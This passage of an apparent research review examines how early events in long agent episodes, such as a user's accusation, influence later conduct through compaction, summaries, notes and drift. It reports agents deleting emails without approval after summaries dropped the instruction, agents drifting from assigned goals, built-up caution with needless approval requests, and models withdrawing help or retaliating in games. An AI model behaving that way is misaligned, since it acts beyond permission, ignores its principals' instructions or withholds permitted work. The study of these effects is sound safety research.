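|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

These models are about a year old, and their scores are weak evidence of how far a current agent would fall. The cause of the decline is also uncertain, because a larger environment, like a larger collection in CorpusQA, creates more chances to make a mistake. If Claude Opus 4.5 handled each 8,000 tokens of environment correctly 96% of the time, regardless of the total length, it would pass 52% of runs at 128,000 tokens and 27% at 256,000. On that assumption, the extra work accounts for much of its decline. The same calculation would put GPT-5.2 below 1% at 128,000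 tokens, where it scored 38.7%, so most of its failures in small environments must have had some other cause.

Some failures occurred because the relevant text was not in the model's context. One agent had to find certain products in a shop's catalogue of more than 200, but it fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped. In environments above 96,000 tokens, most models made few additional tool calls, so they never read part of the text. Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had context windows smaller than 256,000 tokens, and the software cut off their oldest text when it no longer fitted.

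Other failures involved text the agent had already read. One agent found a machine's vibration reading of 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. Another ignored an instruction to keep the column names of an existing file.

Zeng and colleagues then tried several ways of managing the context at 128,000 tokens.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
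| Delete old tool results | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Delete old reasoning | 12.0 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| Compaction | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Tell the model how much room is left | 4.0 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
| Files for notes | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Call tools from a program | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

With 75 runs, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so most of these differences could be chance. Calling tools from a program is the only method that raised all three scores by more than 9 points. The agent writes code that searches every page of a catalogue and returns only the matches, so the other products never enter the context. Compaction changed no score by more than 3 points.

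### Rebuilding programs with a million tokens

ProgramBench gives an agent a compiled program and its documentation. Without internet access, the agent has to write new source code that behaves the same way. The programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite. Anthropic ran the benchmark in September 2026 on 166 of its 200 tasks, leaving out 34 whose original programs failed too many of the hidden tests. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the tests, Claude Fable 5 passed 86.3% and Claude Opus 5 passed 85.4%. The longest of Fable 5.1's episodes filled the whole million-token window.

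The result is good evidence that a current model can do useful work over very long episodes. It doesn't show that the model used the early tokens, because an agent can reread its files. If the agent no longer has a clear record of how it handled command-line options at token 40,000, it can open the source file or run the original program again, which puts the information near the end of the context.

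*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents needed early tokens by removing them. Each time an agent's context reached a set limit, the software replaced its whole history with a summary. The limits ranged from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. OpenAI's models averaged 15 to 28 summaries per run at the lowest limit and no more than about two at the highest. On two ProgramBench tasks, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex stayed roughly level across the limits. The agents evidently did not depend on the text that the summaries replaced, though two tasks are a small sample.

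In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an agent's progress its files preserve. They stopped successful programming runs three quarters of the way through and had Claude Opus 4.8 finish them with no history or summary. It completed 71.9% of the tasks when it had the files as the stopped run had left them, and 15.6% when it had the same number of steps but started from the original files. When it had a summary as well as the files from the stopped run, it completed 86.1%.

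### How a run outlasts its window

Some runs are too long for any current context window. Anthropic reports that on one set of engineering tasks, the strongest models often work on a single task for close to 20 hours. Software can keep such runs going in several ways, which differ in how they handle an accusation made early in the run.

Compaction replaces older text with a summary. Most agent programs trigger it when the context window is 90 to 95% full, according to Salle and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute's testing software does so at 90% by default, according to its guide *Compaction*. Other systems compact much earlier to limit context rot, as *Slipstream* (2026) notes. The version in Anthropic's developer kit starts at 100,000 tokens by default, according to the company's *Context editing*, which gives an example where the summary shrinks the context to 2,000 or 3,000 tokens.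 Developers can also keep the latest turns word for word, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*.

OpenAI's version produces an encrypted item that people cannot read, and the new window may also keep some old messages. In OpenAI's sample output, the user's message stays word for word beside the encrypted item. A forum thread, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, quotes earlier documentation in which all user messages were kept verbatim. Under that rule, the accusation against the billing agent would have stayed in the context for the whole run.

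A developer can also have old tool results deleted from the context. When this option is on, Anthropic's default is to start at 100,000 tokens, keep the last three tool results and replace each older one with a placeholder. The user's messages stay. In the billing example, this would delete the logs showing that the user's own script removed the table, but keep the accusation. The agent would still have anything it had written about the logs, but it would have to reopen them to see the proof.

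Separate settings control whether the model's earlier reasoning is kept. If a developer turns on the deletion of reasoning with its default settings, only the latest turn's reasoning remains, even on models that otherwise keep all of it. The agent's thought at token 50,500 that this user blames others would then disappear at the next user message, although the accusation would remain. Deleting reasoning can also lower performance. When Salle and colleagues removed it before each summary, GPT-5.4's score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's did not fall.

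Note files store information outside the context window. With Anthropic's memory tool, the model receives a warning before old results disappear, so it can save what it needs. In Claude Code, according to claudefa.st's *what survives compaction*, the project's main instruction file comes back in full after compaction, while anything from the conversation survives only in the summary. A remark about the user in that file would therefore return to the context after every compaction. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that sleep between short runs and save information about each run for the next, so a note could outlast the conversation it came from.

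Subagents are separate copies of a model, each with its own context. In one of Anthropic's ProgramBench set-ups, subagents receive instructions from a lead agent but not the original task description. A subagent that reviewed the invoicing page would have no record of the quarrel in its context unless the lead agent passed it on. It might also lack things it needs. When Zeng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a framework that encouraged subagents, its score fell from 34.0% to 26.7%, partly because it started subagents without the tools they needed.

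### What summaries lose

Chen and colleagues tested summaries on 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. Twelve models each compressed the history of a partly finished run to about a tenth of its length. An agent then resumed from the summary, with only as many further steps as the original run had needed. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve. On web research, where the findings existed only in the context, success fell from 52.9% when the summary came a quarter of the way through the run to 34.6% when it came three quarters of the way through.

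Some summaries omitted information and others distorted it. In several failed runs, a summary presented tentative evidence as settled, and the agent stopped too early. *Context Language Models* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also reports lost and invented facts in summaries on very simple tasks. A summary of the billing agent's run could similarly turn "the user thinks the agent deleted the table" into "the agent deleted the table".

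Instructions about conduct are lost more easily than facts about the product. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without approval in 30 of them afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait. Across a larger set of tests, summaries and other shortened contexts kept only 17% of such instructions on average.

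Salle and colleagues found much better retention in 44 real programming sessions, where summaries kept 81% of the users' instructions. The lower figure comes mainly from small open models and from instructions that the researchers inserted once into unrelated conversations, so it is a poor estimate for a leading agent. But even in the real sessions, summaries dropped 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone, compared with 6.2% of the descriptions of what to build. A summariser presumably keeps what the agent needs to continue, which doesn't include instructions on what to leave alone.

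An accusation is even less necessary for continuing the task. Anthropic's default request for a summary covers the task, the current state, discoveries, next steps and context such as user preferences. It doesn't cover how the user has behaved, though a model might mention the quarrel under "errors encountered". *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* lists the loss of constraints, decisions or exact details from summaries as a problem, and Anthropic tells developers what to do when it happens.

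Position and length also affect summarisers, which are themselves models reading a long context. Most summarisers that Wang and colleagues tested kept an instruction more often when it came late in the conversation, closer to the request for a summary. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that a model asked to compress 96,000 tokens wrote short and inconsistent summaries. The best current models probably do better, but a summariser is still more likely to miss an accusation near the start of a long context than one near the end.

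### The accusation in a run of four million tokens

Suppose the billing agent's run lasts four million tokens, and the software replaces the whole context with a summary whenever the context reaches 800,000 tokens. The accusation is at token 50,000. If we ignore the few thousand tokens each summary takes up, the run fills five windows, with compactions at 800,000, 1.6 million, 2.4 million and 3.2 million tokens.

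The accusation is then in the context word for word from token 50,000 to token 800,000, which is 750,000 tokens or about 19% of the run. Needle tests and MRCR apply only to this part. For the last 80% of the run, the model cannot read the accusation, which can affect the agent only through the summary, notes, files, or later text that it shaped.

If each summary keeps an existing mention of the quarrel with probability p, the mention reaches the fifth window, after four summaries, with probability p⁴. That is 81% for p = 0.95, 41% for p = 0.8 and 6% for p = 0.5.

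The ProgramBench runs by Salle and colleagues give a rough idea of realistic values. The task began with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, 69% of the rules were still in the context after the first summary and 36% after the tenth, so each summary after the first kept about 93% of the remaining rules. At those rates, a rule would reach the fifth window 56% of the time. The rates varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries contained 83% of the rules on average, and GPT-5.3-Codex's only 9%. The rates may also be different for a quarrel, and nobody has measured how often summaries mention one.

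### Two possible summaries

Suppose the first summary is 5,000 tokens long and includes the line "User hostile, blamed agent for missing table." Just before compaction, the accusation was 750,000 tokens back. Just after, a statement about it is at most 5,000 tokens back, and attention is spread over far fewer tokens. By the dilution formula, the weight on a token with a ten-point advantage would rise from 0.03 among 800,000 tokens to 0.82 among 5,000. The line also benefits from being near the start of the window.

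The line gets farther back as the second window fills, until the next summary includes a new copy of it. At token 3.21 million, the user's original words are 3.16 million tokens back in the run, but the newest copy of the line is only about 10,000 tokens back.

The line differs from the event in content as well as position. It turns one accusation into a description of the person, "user hostile", and leaves out that the user's own script deleted the table. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that errors of this kind cannot be detected from the summary alone, so an agent in the third window cannot notice them from what it can read. The full history may still be in storage, but *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that an agent no longer works from it after compaction. Giving agents a saved copy of the whole history did not raise their scores in the experiments by Salle and colleagues.

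Now suppose the summary lists only which tables the agent has moved, which come next and which checks to run. If the files, notes and later messages are also the same as they would have been with a polite user, the accusation has no further effect, however strongly it influenced the first 750,000 tokens after it.

The files and the user's messages would probably show different effects of an early quarrel. An angry user may still write curtly at token 900,000, and the agent may have adopted a rule to ask for written confirmation before it changes any table. The summary would then list the rule as part of the procedure, without the reason for it. Later agents could follow the rule for three million tokens with nothing in their context about the quarrel.

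Wang and colleagues found evidence that agents carry early text forward in this way. They took 126 instructions from real programming tasks and kept only the last five turns of each run, which should have removed nearly everything from the start. Yet 17.5% of the instructions still appeared in the remaining text, compared with at most 0.4% of instructions that the researchers had inserted. In some runs, the agent had restated the instruction while it worked. An agent could also restate a conclusion about the user, although it has less reason to repeat a grievance than an instruction.

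With some serving software, deleted text could still have a direct effect. Shao and colleagues let models edit their own context and, to save computation, reused the stored vectors of the text that came after a deletion. Those vectors still contain information from the deleted text. Ordinary serving software removes this trace by recomputing everything after the first change. OpenAI's encrypted item is harder to assess because outsiders can't read it to check whether it contains anything about the quarrel.

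After a run's first compaction, the number of tokens between an event and a decision is therefore a poor guide to the event's influence. At token 810,000, the same accusation might have no effect or be among the most prominent facts in the context, depending on whether a summariser included a sentence about it.

This also reduces the input needed to test influence. An experimenter could take the summary and files from runs with and without the accusation, swap the summaries, and have fresh agents continue from all four combinations. Comparing the results would separate any effect of what the summariser wrote from any effect of the agent's earlier work in the files. If each trial needed only 20,000 tokens, the 3,140 reviews in the earlier example would take about 63 million tokens of input, compared with 2.7 billion at a length of 850,000.

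## Experiments on whether earlier context changes later opinions and conduct

Recall tests measure what a model can report about earlier text, while a smaller group of experiments measures whether that text changes the model's later answers and choices when nobody asks about it. The simplest design is to ask a model a question, fill its context with other material, and then repeat the question.

### Asking before and after

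*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this design with six models and four kinds of activity. In the debate task, two models with opposing initial views argued about how to answer a question. In the persuasion task, one model tried for ten rounds to change the other's mind with an assigned technique, such as presenting information or evoking empathy. In the reading task, a model read and summarized a political text. In the research task, a model searched the web for material about such a text and wrote a report.

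The debate and persuasion experiments used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model had accepted and another had refused as unsafe, each run three times. The reading and research experiments used 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion, and 14 sets of texts, half conservative and half progressive.

Geng and colleagues measured a model's stated beliefs by having it choose between two opposing statements. They measured its behavior by giving it a practical task in which each option implied a side, and the model often chose by selecting a software tool. For example, a model that says it supports veganism may or may not book a vegan restaurant. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed, with stated beliefs first and behavior second.

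| Model | Debate | Persuasion by information | Reading | Research |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
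| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

GPT-5 changed more than half of its stated beliefs after a debate, and nearly three quarters when the other model argued from information. Reading had a smaller effect, and research usually had an even smaller one, probably because the research agents collected short excerpts instead of whole texts.

Geng and colleagues also varied the persuasion from 2 to 10 rounds. Most of the change in stated beliefs came early, while behavior kept changing as the conversation went on. Someone who checked only a model's stated opinions might therefore conclude too early that it had stopped changing.

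The reading experiment compared the effects of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens of four texts, two conservative and two progressive. Reading more of the conservative texts generally changed more beliefs, while on the progressive texts a model's views either shifted early or hardly shifted at all. The models already held mostly progressive views, so they had more room to move in the conservative direction.

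The changes did not depend on the sentences most relevant to each question, which Geng and colleagues identified and blanked out. On a small set of conservative texts and questions, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers both with the full text and with 200 of these sentences missing. But 200 sentences are a small part of a book, and the rest still expressed the same outlook. The model had also just summarized the text, so its own account of that outlook was probably near the end of the context.

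### How much of the change comes from the context

A model may change its answer even when nothing new has entered its context, because it picks its words partly at random. If it chooses one side with probability q each time, two independent answers differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 9.5% for q = 0.95 and 32% for q = 0.8. An experimenter could measure this variation by asking twice with only neutral text in between. Geng and colleagues report no such control with their main results, so the percentages in the table probably overstate the effect of context.

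GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated beliefs after research, so random variation can hardly explain the 13.5% it changed on the same questions after reading. Random changes would also tend to cancel out, but GPT-5 chose the conservative side 7.2 points more often after conservative texts and 1.4 points less often after progressive ones.

The evidence that earlier context changes behavior is weaker. Grok 4 changed about a quarter of its actions after reading and about the same share after research, although reading changed its stated beliefs far more than research did. Much of that quarter could be ordinary variation between runs. Under persuasion, though, behavior changed more as the rounds went on, which random variation would not produce.

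The choice of questions for the debates may also inflate the results. Suppose a model refuses a borderline request in 30% of runs, and the request enters the experiment because the model happened to refuse it. The model would comply 70% of the time if asked again, without hearing any argument.

Even the changes that context did cause are only loosely comparable to an effect of the accusation against the billing agent. The longest texts had 80,000 words, roughly a tenth of a million-token window. The second question came straight after the exposure, and Geng and colleagues did not test whether the changes fade. The models also read a great deal of material that dealt with the question or came from a clear political position, whereas the accusation is a single message unrelated to the later request. A model that drops a needless refusal after hearing a good argument may also be reasoning well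 rather than forming an attitude toward someone.

### Drift in manner

Other researchers look for drift, a gradual change over a long conversation. In persona drift, a model moves away from the assistant character that its developer trained. In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). They suspected that the opening instructions lose influence as the conversation grows, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), which is consistent with dilution.

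How much a model drifts also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal vectors of three models over conversations of up to 15 turns. The models drifted in conversations about philosophy or a user's emotional problems, but only slightly in coding and writing.

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested for drift in 57 real agent sessions, most of them programming work. The researchers copied the context at several points in a session and asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as which programming language was its favorite. Another model rated from 0 to 3 how closely the answer kept to an assistant's usual reserve. "I don't have preferences" would score high, and enthusiastically naming Python would score low. As a control, the researchers asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length.

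In one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real work than after the filler. Across all the sessions, this drift was already present at the first of ten checkpoints and then narrowed slightly. Compaction changed the drift by an average of only 0.03 points. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects produced about as much drift as the real history. The drift therefore seems to come from having agent work in the context, whatever happened during that work.

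The size of the effect is uncertain. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap was 0.165 points with the main judge, but whether the gap was positive at all varied across five different judges. Most comparisons used only about 30,000 characters of context, although full histories gave the same pattern. The gap also varies widely among newer models. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, GPT-6 had almost none, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between.

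Some questions were directly about the user, such as "What do you think of me?" and "Are we friends?" In six models that drifted, these questions had the largest average gap, 0.63 points. But the judge rated only how reserved the answers were, so a lower score could mean that the model had become warmer, colder or just more talkative.

A reminder of about 78 tokens reversed the drift. It described the model as an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, and it included an example of a terse answer. Claude Sonnet 5's average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91, and 100 messages later it was still close to the maximum. An unrelated exercise, such as converting kilometres to metres, raised the score to about 2, so part of the recovery came from the interruption itself. The rest is unsurprising, because the reminder specified how to answer. Recent text can evidently outweigh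 a long history in a model's answers about itself, but the test does not show whether the model would also treat the user differently.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, likewise found that drift levels off. They measured how far the word probabilities of three open models departed from those of GPT-4.1 over conversations of about ten turns. The distance varied around a steady level, and reminders of the user's goal lowered that level from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. These data are good evidence that drift did not grow over about ten turns, but weaker evidence that anything corrected it. Dongre and colleagues infer a restoring force because unusually large distances tended to shrink at the next turn, but this also happens in any series that varies randomly around a fixed average.

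### Drift in goals

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent managing a simulated investment fund would keep following its instructions to maximize profit while news and messages from stakeholders pressed it to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini did so almost perfectly.

The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted for 30 steps. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. With thinking turned on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognized the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. A long record of actions changed how agents behaved even when they had withstood direct pressure.

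A model's own earlier actions can have the same effect. In another test, each agent pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its opening instructions to make lower emissions the goal. The non-thinking versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profit. The thinking version of Sonnet usually switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

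### From one turn to the next

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured how far one answer affects the next. They gave three open models conversations made of similar questions and recorded whether each answer was a refusal, agreed too readily with the user, or contained a factual error. For each kind of answer, they added two probabilities:

P(yes now | yes last time) + P(no now | no last time)

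The sum is 1 if the last answer makes no difference. It averaged 1.57 and 1.59 on two sets of questions for refusals, 1.14 and 1.33 for agreeing too readily, and about 1.12 for factual errors. It ranged from 0.99 to 1.40 in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers did not test on refusals.

Similar questions would often get similar answers even if the previous answer had no effect. To check for this, Simhi and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the same question after different previous answers, and found that the previous answer affected the next one.

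If only the last answer matters, the effect of an early answer is multiplied by the sum minus 1 at each turn. For refusals this factor is about 0.58, which leaves 7% of the effect after five turns and 0.4% after ten. Answers two and three turns back had small effects of their own, so the true decline may be slower. When the researchers shuffled the questions so that each turn changed the subject, most of the dependence disappeared. The billing agent also changes subject when it moves from a missing table to an invoicing page, although the user and the project stay the same.

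### Rude, abusive and exploitative treatment

*No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a history of polite or rude requests affects later answers. Five models answered questions in three languages, and software scored the answers from 0 to 100 on eight measures, including coherence, readability and toxicity. The table shows the average score after a polite history minus the average after a rude one.

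| Language | Gemini Pro | GPT-4o Mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-Chat | Llama 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | +4.0 | +0.9 | +1.1 | +4.5 | +6.1 |
| Hindi | +0.5 | +0.9 | +2.5 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Spanish | −1.5 | +1.2 | −3.7 | +6.1 | −0.6 |

All five models scored higher after politeness in English, but only three did in Hindi and two in Spanish. The models are old, and the scores only crudely measure how they treated the user. One of the eight measures compares an answer with the user's earlier questions, so rude wording in those questions could lower the score even if the answer stayed the same.

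Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, tested newer models with harsher treatment. A user asked for help with a harmless task and then became more hostile over five messages, moving from frustration to insults to sustained abuse. In 384 conversations, no model unconditionally stopped helping in the first three replies. Models did so in the fourth reply in four conversations and in the fifth reply in 62.

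In that last reply, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended its help unconditionally in 24 of 48 conversations and GPT-5.6 Sol in 15. An offer to help is a poor guide to whether a model is still helping. Claude Fable 5 always offered to continue and never ended its help unconditionally, but it did some work on the task in only 7 of 48 replies, compared with 44 for Grok 4.5.

The late withdrawals could come from the accumulated abuse or from the last message alone, which was the harshest. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two. A polite sixth message on another subject would have better tested whether the earlier abuse still affected how the model treated the user.

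*From Apology to Action* (2026) tested something closer to retaliation. Models played a game in which each player could cooperate or defect, and the researchers recorded how a model responded after another player exploited it. Mistral's model defected in 59 of 60 trials, Gemini in 39, Claude in 28 and GPT-5.5 in 2. But defecting against someone who has just exploited you can be a sensible strategy. The exploitation was also recent and directly relevant to the choice, whereas an old accusation doesn't affect how many flaws an invoicing page has.

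No published study appears to have placed a single hostile or kind message early in a long episode and then measured how the model behaved toward the same user in unrelated work. Existing experiments either repeat the treatment, measure its effect soon afterwards, or test its effect on a decision it is relevant to.

### Emotion inside the model

A lasting mood might be visible in a model's internal vectors even if its answers seemed normal. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for one in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They then averaged the model's internal vectors over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. This gave them an emotion vector for each emotion, which is a direction that the model's internal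 vectors tend toward when that emotion is relevant.

These vectors affect what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of activities and added an emotion vector to the tokens describing some of them. The model chose those activities less often when the vector was "hostile" and more often when it was "blissful". They stress that this does not mean the model feels anything.

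The emotion vectors mostly tracked whatever emotion was relevant to the current phrase or the words about to follow, but earlier text could still affect them. In one test, a user said that a marriage had been going either "really hard" or "really good", then described an anniversary party in identical words. The later layers still differed between the two versions during the description of the party, and differed strongly just before the reply. In another test, when a text referred again to a person it had described as calm, the vector for calm rose again, apparently because the model had retrieved that emotion.

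The researchers also trained a classifier to detect a character's lasting emotion, even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. It was right 39 to 83% of the time on five kinds of dialogue, compared with 6.7% by chance. But on ordinary documents, the passages it responded to most had little emotional content, so the classifier had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The researchers suggest that if the model does represent a lasting emotional state, it may do so in a more complicated form, or only implicitly in the stored keys and values, from which attention can recall it.

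This evidence suggests that the billing agent would not stay in a bad mood for 800,000 tokens. Any emotional effect of the accusation on the design review would have to come from text or stored vectors that the model draws on during the review. New messages from the user might prompt the model to draw on them, since they bring up the same person again. But these tests covered passages of a few sentences, and retrieval over hundreds of thousands of tokens could be much weaker. Criticism also doesn't necessarily evoke hostility. When a user complained that the last answer had been a waste of time, activation of the "loving" vector rose before the reply, as it did in all the similar scenarios the researchers tried.

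*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found similarly organized emotion vectors in two open models, so such vectors are not peculiar to Claude. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) gives reason for caution about what these vectors represent. It used averages of fixed word vectors, which ignore context, to reproduce much of the evidence that emotions can be read from a text. A successful reading may therefore reflect little more than vocabulary. The experiments that changed the model's choices by adding vectors avoid this objection, so they are stronger evidence that the vectors matter.

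### Why recall scores cannot settle the question

Recall scores support two tempting arguments about grudges, where a grudge means a lasting tendency to treat someone worse. One is that models recall poorly at depth, so they cannot hold a grudge. The other is that they recall well at depth, so they can. Both overlook part of what determines the effect, which is roughly

effect = a × s

where a is the chance that information from the event reaches the current computation by any route, and s is the average change in conduct when it does.

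Earlier information can still affect an agent when its recall score is low, but the first argument treats a low score as if *a*, the share of reviews in which the information arrives, were zero. Grok 4's political answers still changed after the sentences most relevant to each question were removed, and information can also arrive through later messages or a summary. If *a* is only 0.2 but the agent mentions one flaw fewer whenever the information arrives, the average loss is still 0.2 flaws per review.

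The second argument leaves out s, which can be zero even when recall is perfect. The game in *From Apology to Action* shows how much s can vary. The exploitation was recent, so poor recall at depth cannot explain why GPT-5.5 defected in 3% of trials and Mistral's model in 98%. The models differ in what they do with the information, and developers can change that through training.

### One event and a repeated pattern

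Nearly all the large effects in these experiments followed repeated exposure. Geng and colleagues used ten rounds of persuasion or a long text, Menon and colleagues used 30 steps of drifted conduct, and Guey and colleagues found that models stopped helping only after several hostile messages. These results are fair evidence about the effect of a user mistreating an agent throughout an episode, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a single accusation.

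Repetition strengthens an influence partly because it leaves more copies in the context. If the user makes a similar accusation every 50,000 tokens, a context of 850,000 tokens contains 17 of them. Under the dilution formula, 17 tokens with a ten-point advantage have a combined weight of 0.31 in a context of that length, compared with about 0.03 for one. The latest accusation is also never more than 50,000 tokens back. After a compaction, new accusations soon enter the context even if the summary leaves out all the old ones.

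An agent can also predict a user's reaction to the next mistake better from 17 angry messages than from one, which may only reflect a bad morning. If the agent then documents its work more carefully, it may simply be acting on that prediction.

In real conversations, hostile messages tend to come in clusters. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) analysed 721,020 pairs of an assistant's reply and the user's next message. The odds of a hostile message were 1.56 to 2.19 times as high when the assistant had just apologized. Apologies may not be the cause, since assistants probably apologize most when a conversation is already going badly. Because hostile messages cluster, a study of old accusations in real logs would often also measure the effects of recent ones.

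A single event can also start a pattern in the agent's own conduct, such as a run of guarded messages. An agent's past conduct can strongly influence what it does next, as with the agents that kept pursuing profit after their instructions changed. Results from Simhi and colleagues suggest that a pattern started by a single event usually weakens within a few turns when the subject changes, unless the user's later messages or the agent's notes keep renewing it.

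## Reports from deployed and simulated agents

In most of the experiments on opinions and conduct, researchers chose the earlier text and tested its effect soon afterwards. Deployed agents work with real users, sometimes for many hours, but nobody controls what happens earlier in these episodes. Developers' guides, monitoring of live conversations and some well-known breakdowns show how models behave late in such episodes, but they are weaker evidence of why models behave that way.

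### Caution that builds up

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) lists problems developers may see with the company's newest public model. One is that caution builds up, so agents ask for approvals they don't need or hold back routine work. The billing agent would have this problem if it started asking the user to confirm every change to a scratch table nobody depended on.

Caution could build up within a conversation because each request for approval stays in the context, and the agent continues from a record in which it always asks first. Simhi and colleagues found that one refusal makes another more likely, and needless requests for approval might persist in the same way.

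Caution could also build up in the notes and rules that an agent carries from one conversation to the next. If an agent writes a new rule after every mishap and never deletes one, it will become steadily more cautious, even if each rule is sensible. With ten rules that apply independently and each require approval for 5% of its actions, it would have to ask for approval for about 40% of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

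The symptoms fit both explanations, and both may be true. Several sections of the guide suggest removing lines from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or from agents' notes and rules. This advice isn't limited to caution, so it is only weak evidence that the notes cause it. A developer could check by starting a new conversation with the same notes. If the agent still asks for needless approvals, the old conversation isn't needed to explain them. Either way, the caution may have nothing to do with the user.

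Some behavior that looks like caution comes from the effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks. According to the guide, Fable 5.2 sometimes ends its turn before the work is done, listing what remains or offering to continue, and it does this more often at low and medium effort. Developers can change the setting during a conversation. If the billing agent's developer lowered it at token 600,000 to save money, the agent might start leaving work unfinished, and a user who remembered the quarrel could mistake this for a reaction to it.

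The guide also warns developers against editing earlier messages in a conversation. If they change one and send the conversation back with the model's reasoning, Anthropic's service can reject the request. New instructions should go in the newest turn. A developer who wanted to undo the effect of the accusation would therefore do better to add a message explaining that the user's own script deleted the table than to remove the accusation. The added message would also benefit from being recent.

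### Expressed affect in live conversations

Some system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, now include data on affect, the emotion a model expresses in its text. For the September 2026 card on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used Clio, a tool that analyzes conversations automatically and returns only aggregate statistics. Clio graded about 20,000 conversations in the chat application and about 20,000 in Claude Code, all from pre-release trials of Mythos 5.1.

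In the chat application, 74.5% of conversations were neutral, 24.0% were positive and 1.5% were negative. The table lists the causes of the negative ones, with approximate numbers calculated from the percentages.

| Cause of negative affect | Share of negative conversations | Number in 20,000 conversations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Repeated errors that the user had to correct | 32.3% | 97 |
| Flawed documents or other products | 24.6% | 74 |
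| Breaking agreed rules | 17.5% | 53 |
| Inaccurate or invented information | 15.9% | 48 |
| Abuse by the user | 8.1% | 24 |
| Users in crisis or discussing serious harm | 1.7% | 5 |

The first four causes are kinds of task failure and together make up 90.3%. In Claude Code, only 0.7% of sessions were negative, all because of task failure.

These figures describe whole conversations, without recording when negative affect appears or how long it lasts. A failure in the third exchange counts the same as one in the three hundredth, so the figures can't show whether negative affect becomes more common as an episode goes on. Even a breakdown by length would be hard to interpret, because longer conversations have more chances to go badly. If each exchange had a 0.1% chance of producing negative affect, whatever happened before, it would appear in 0.5% of conversations with five exchanges and 4.9%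 of those with fifty.

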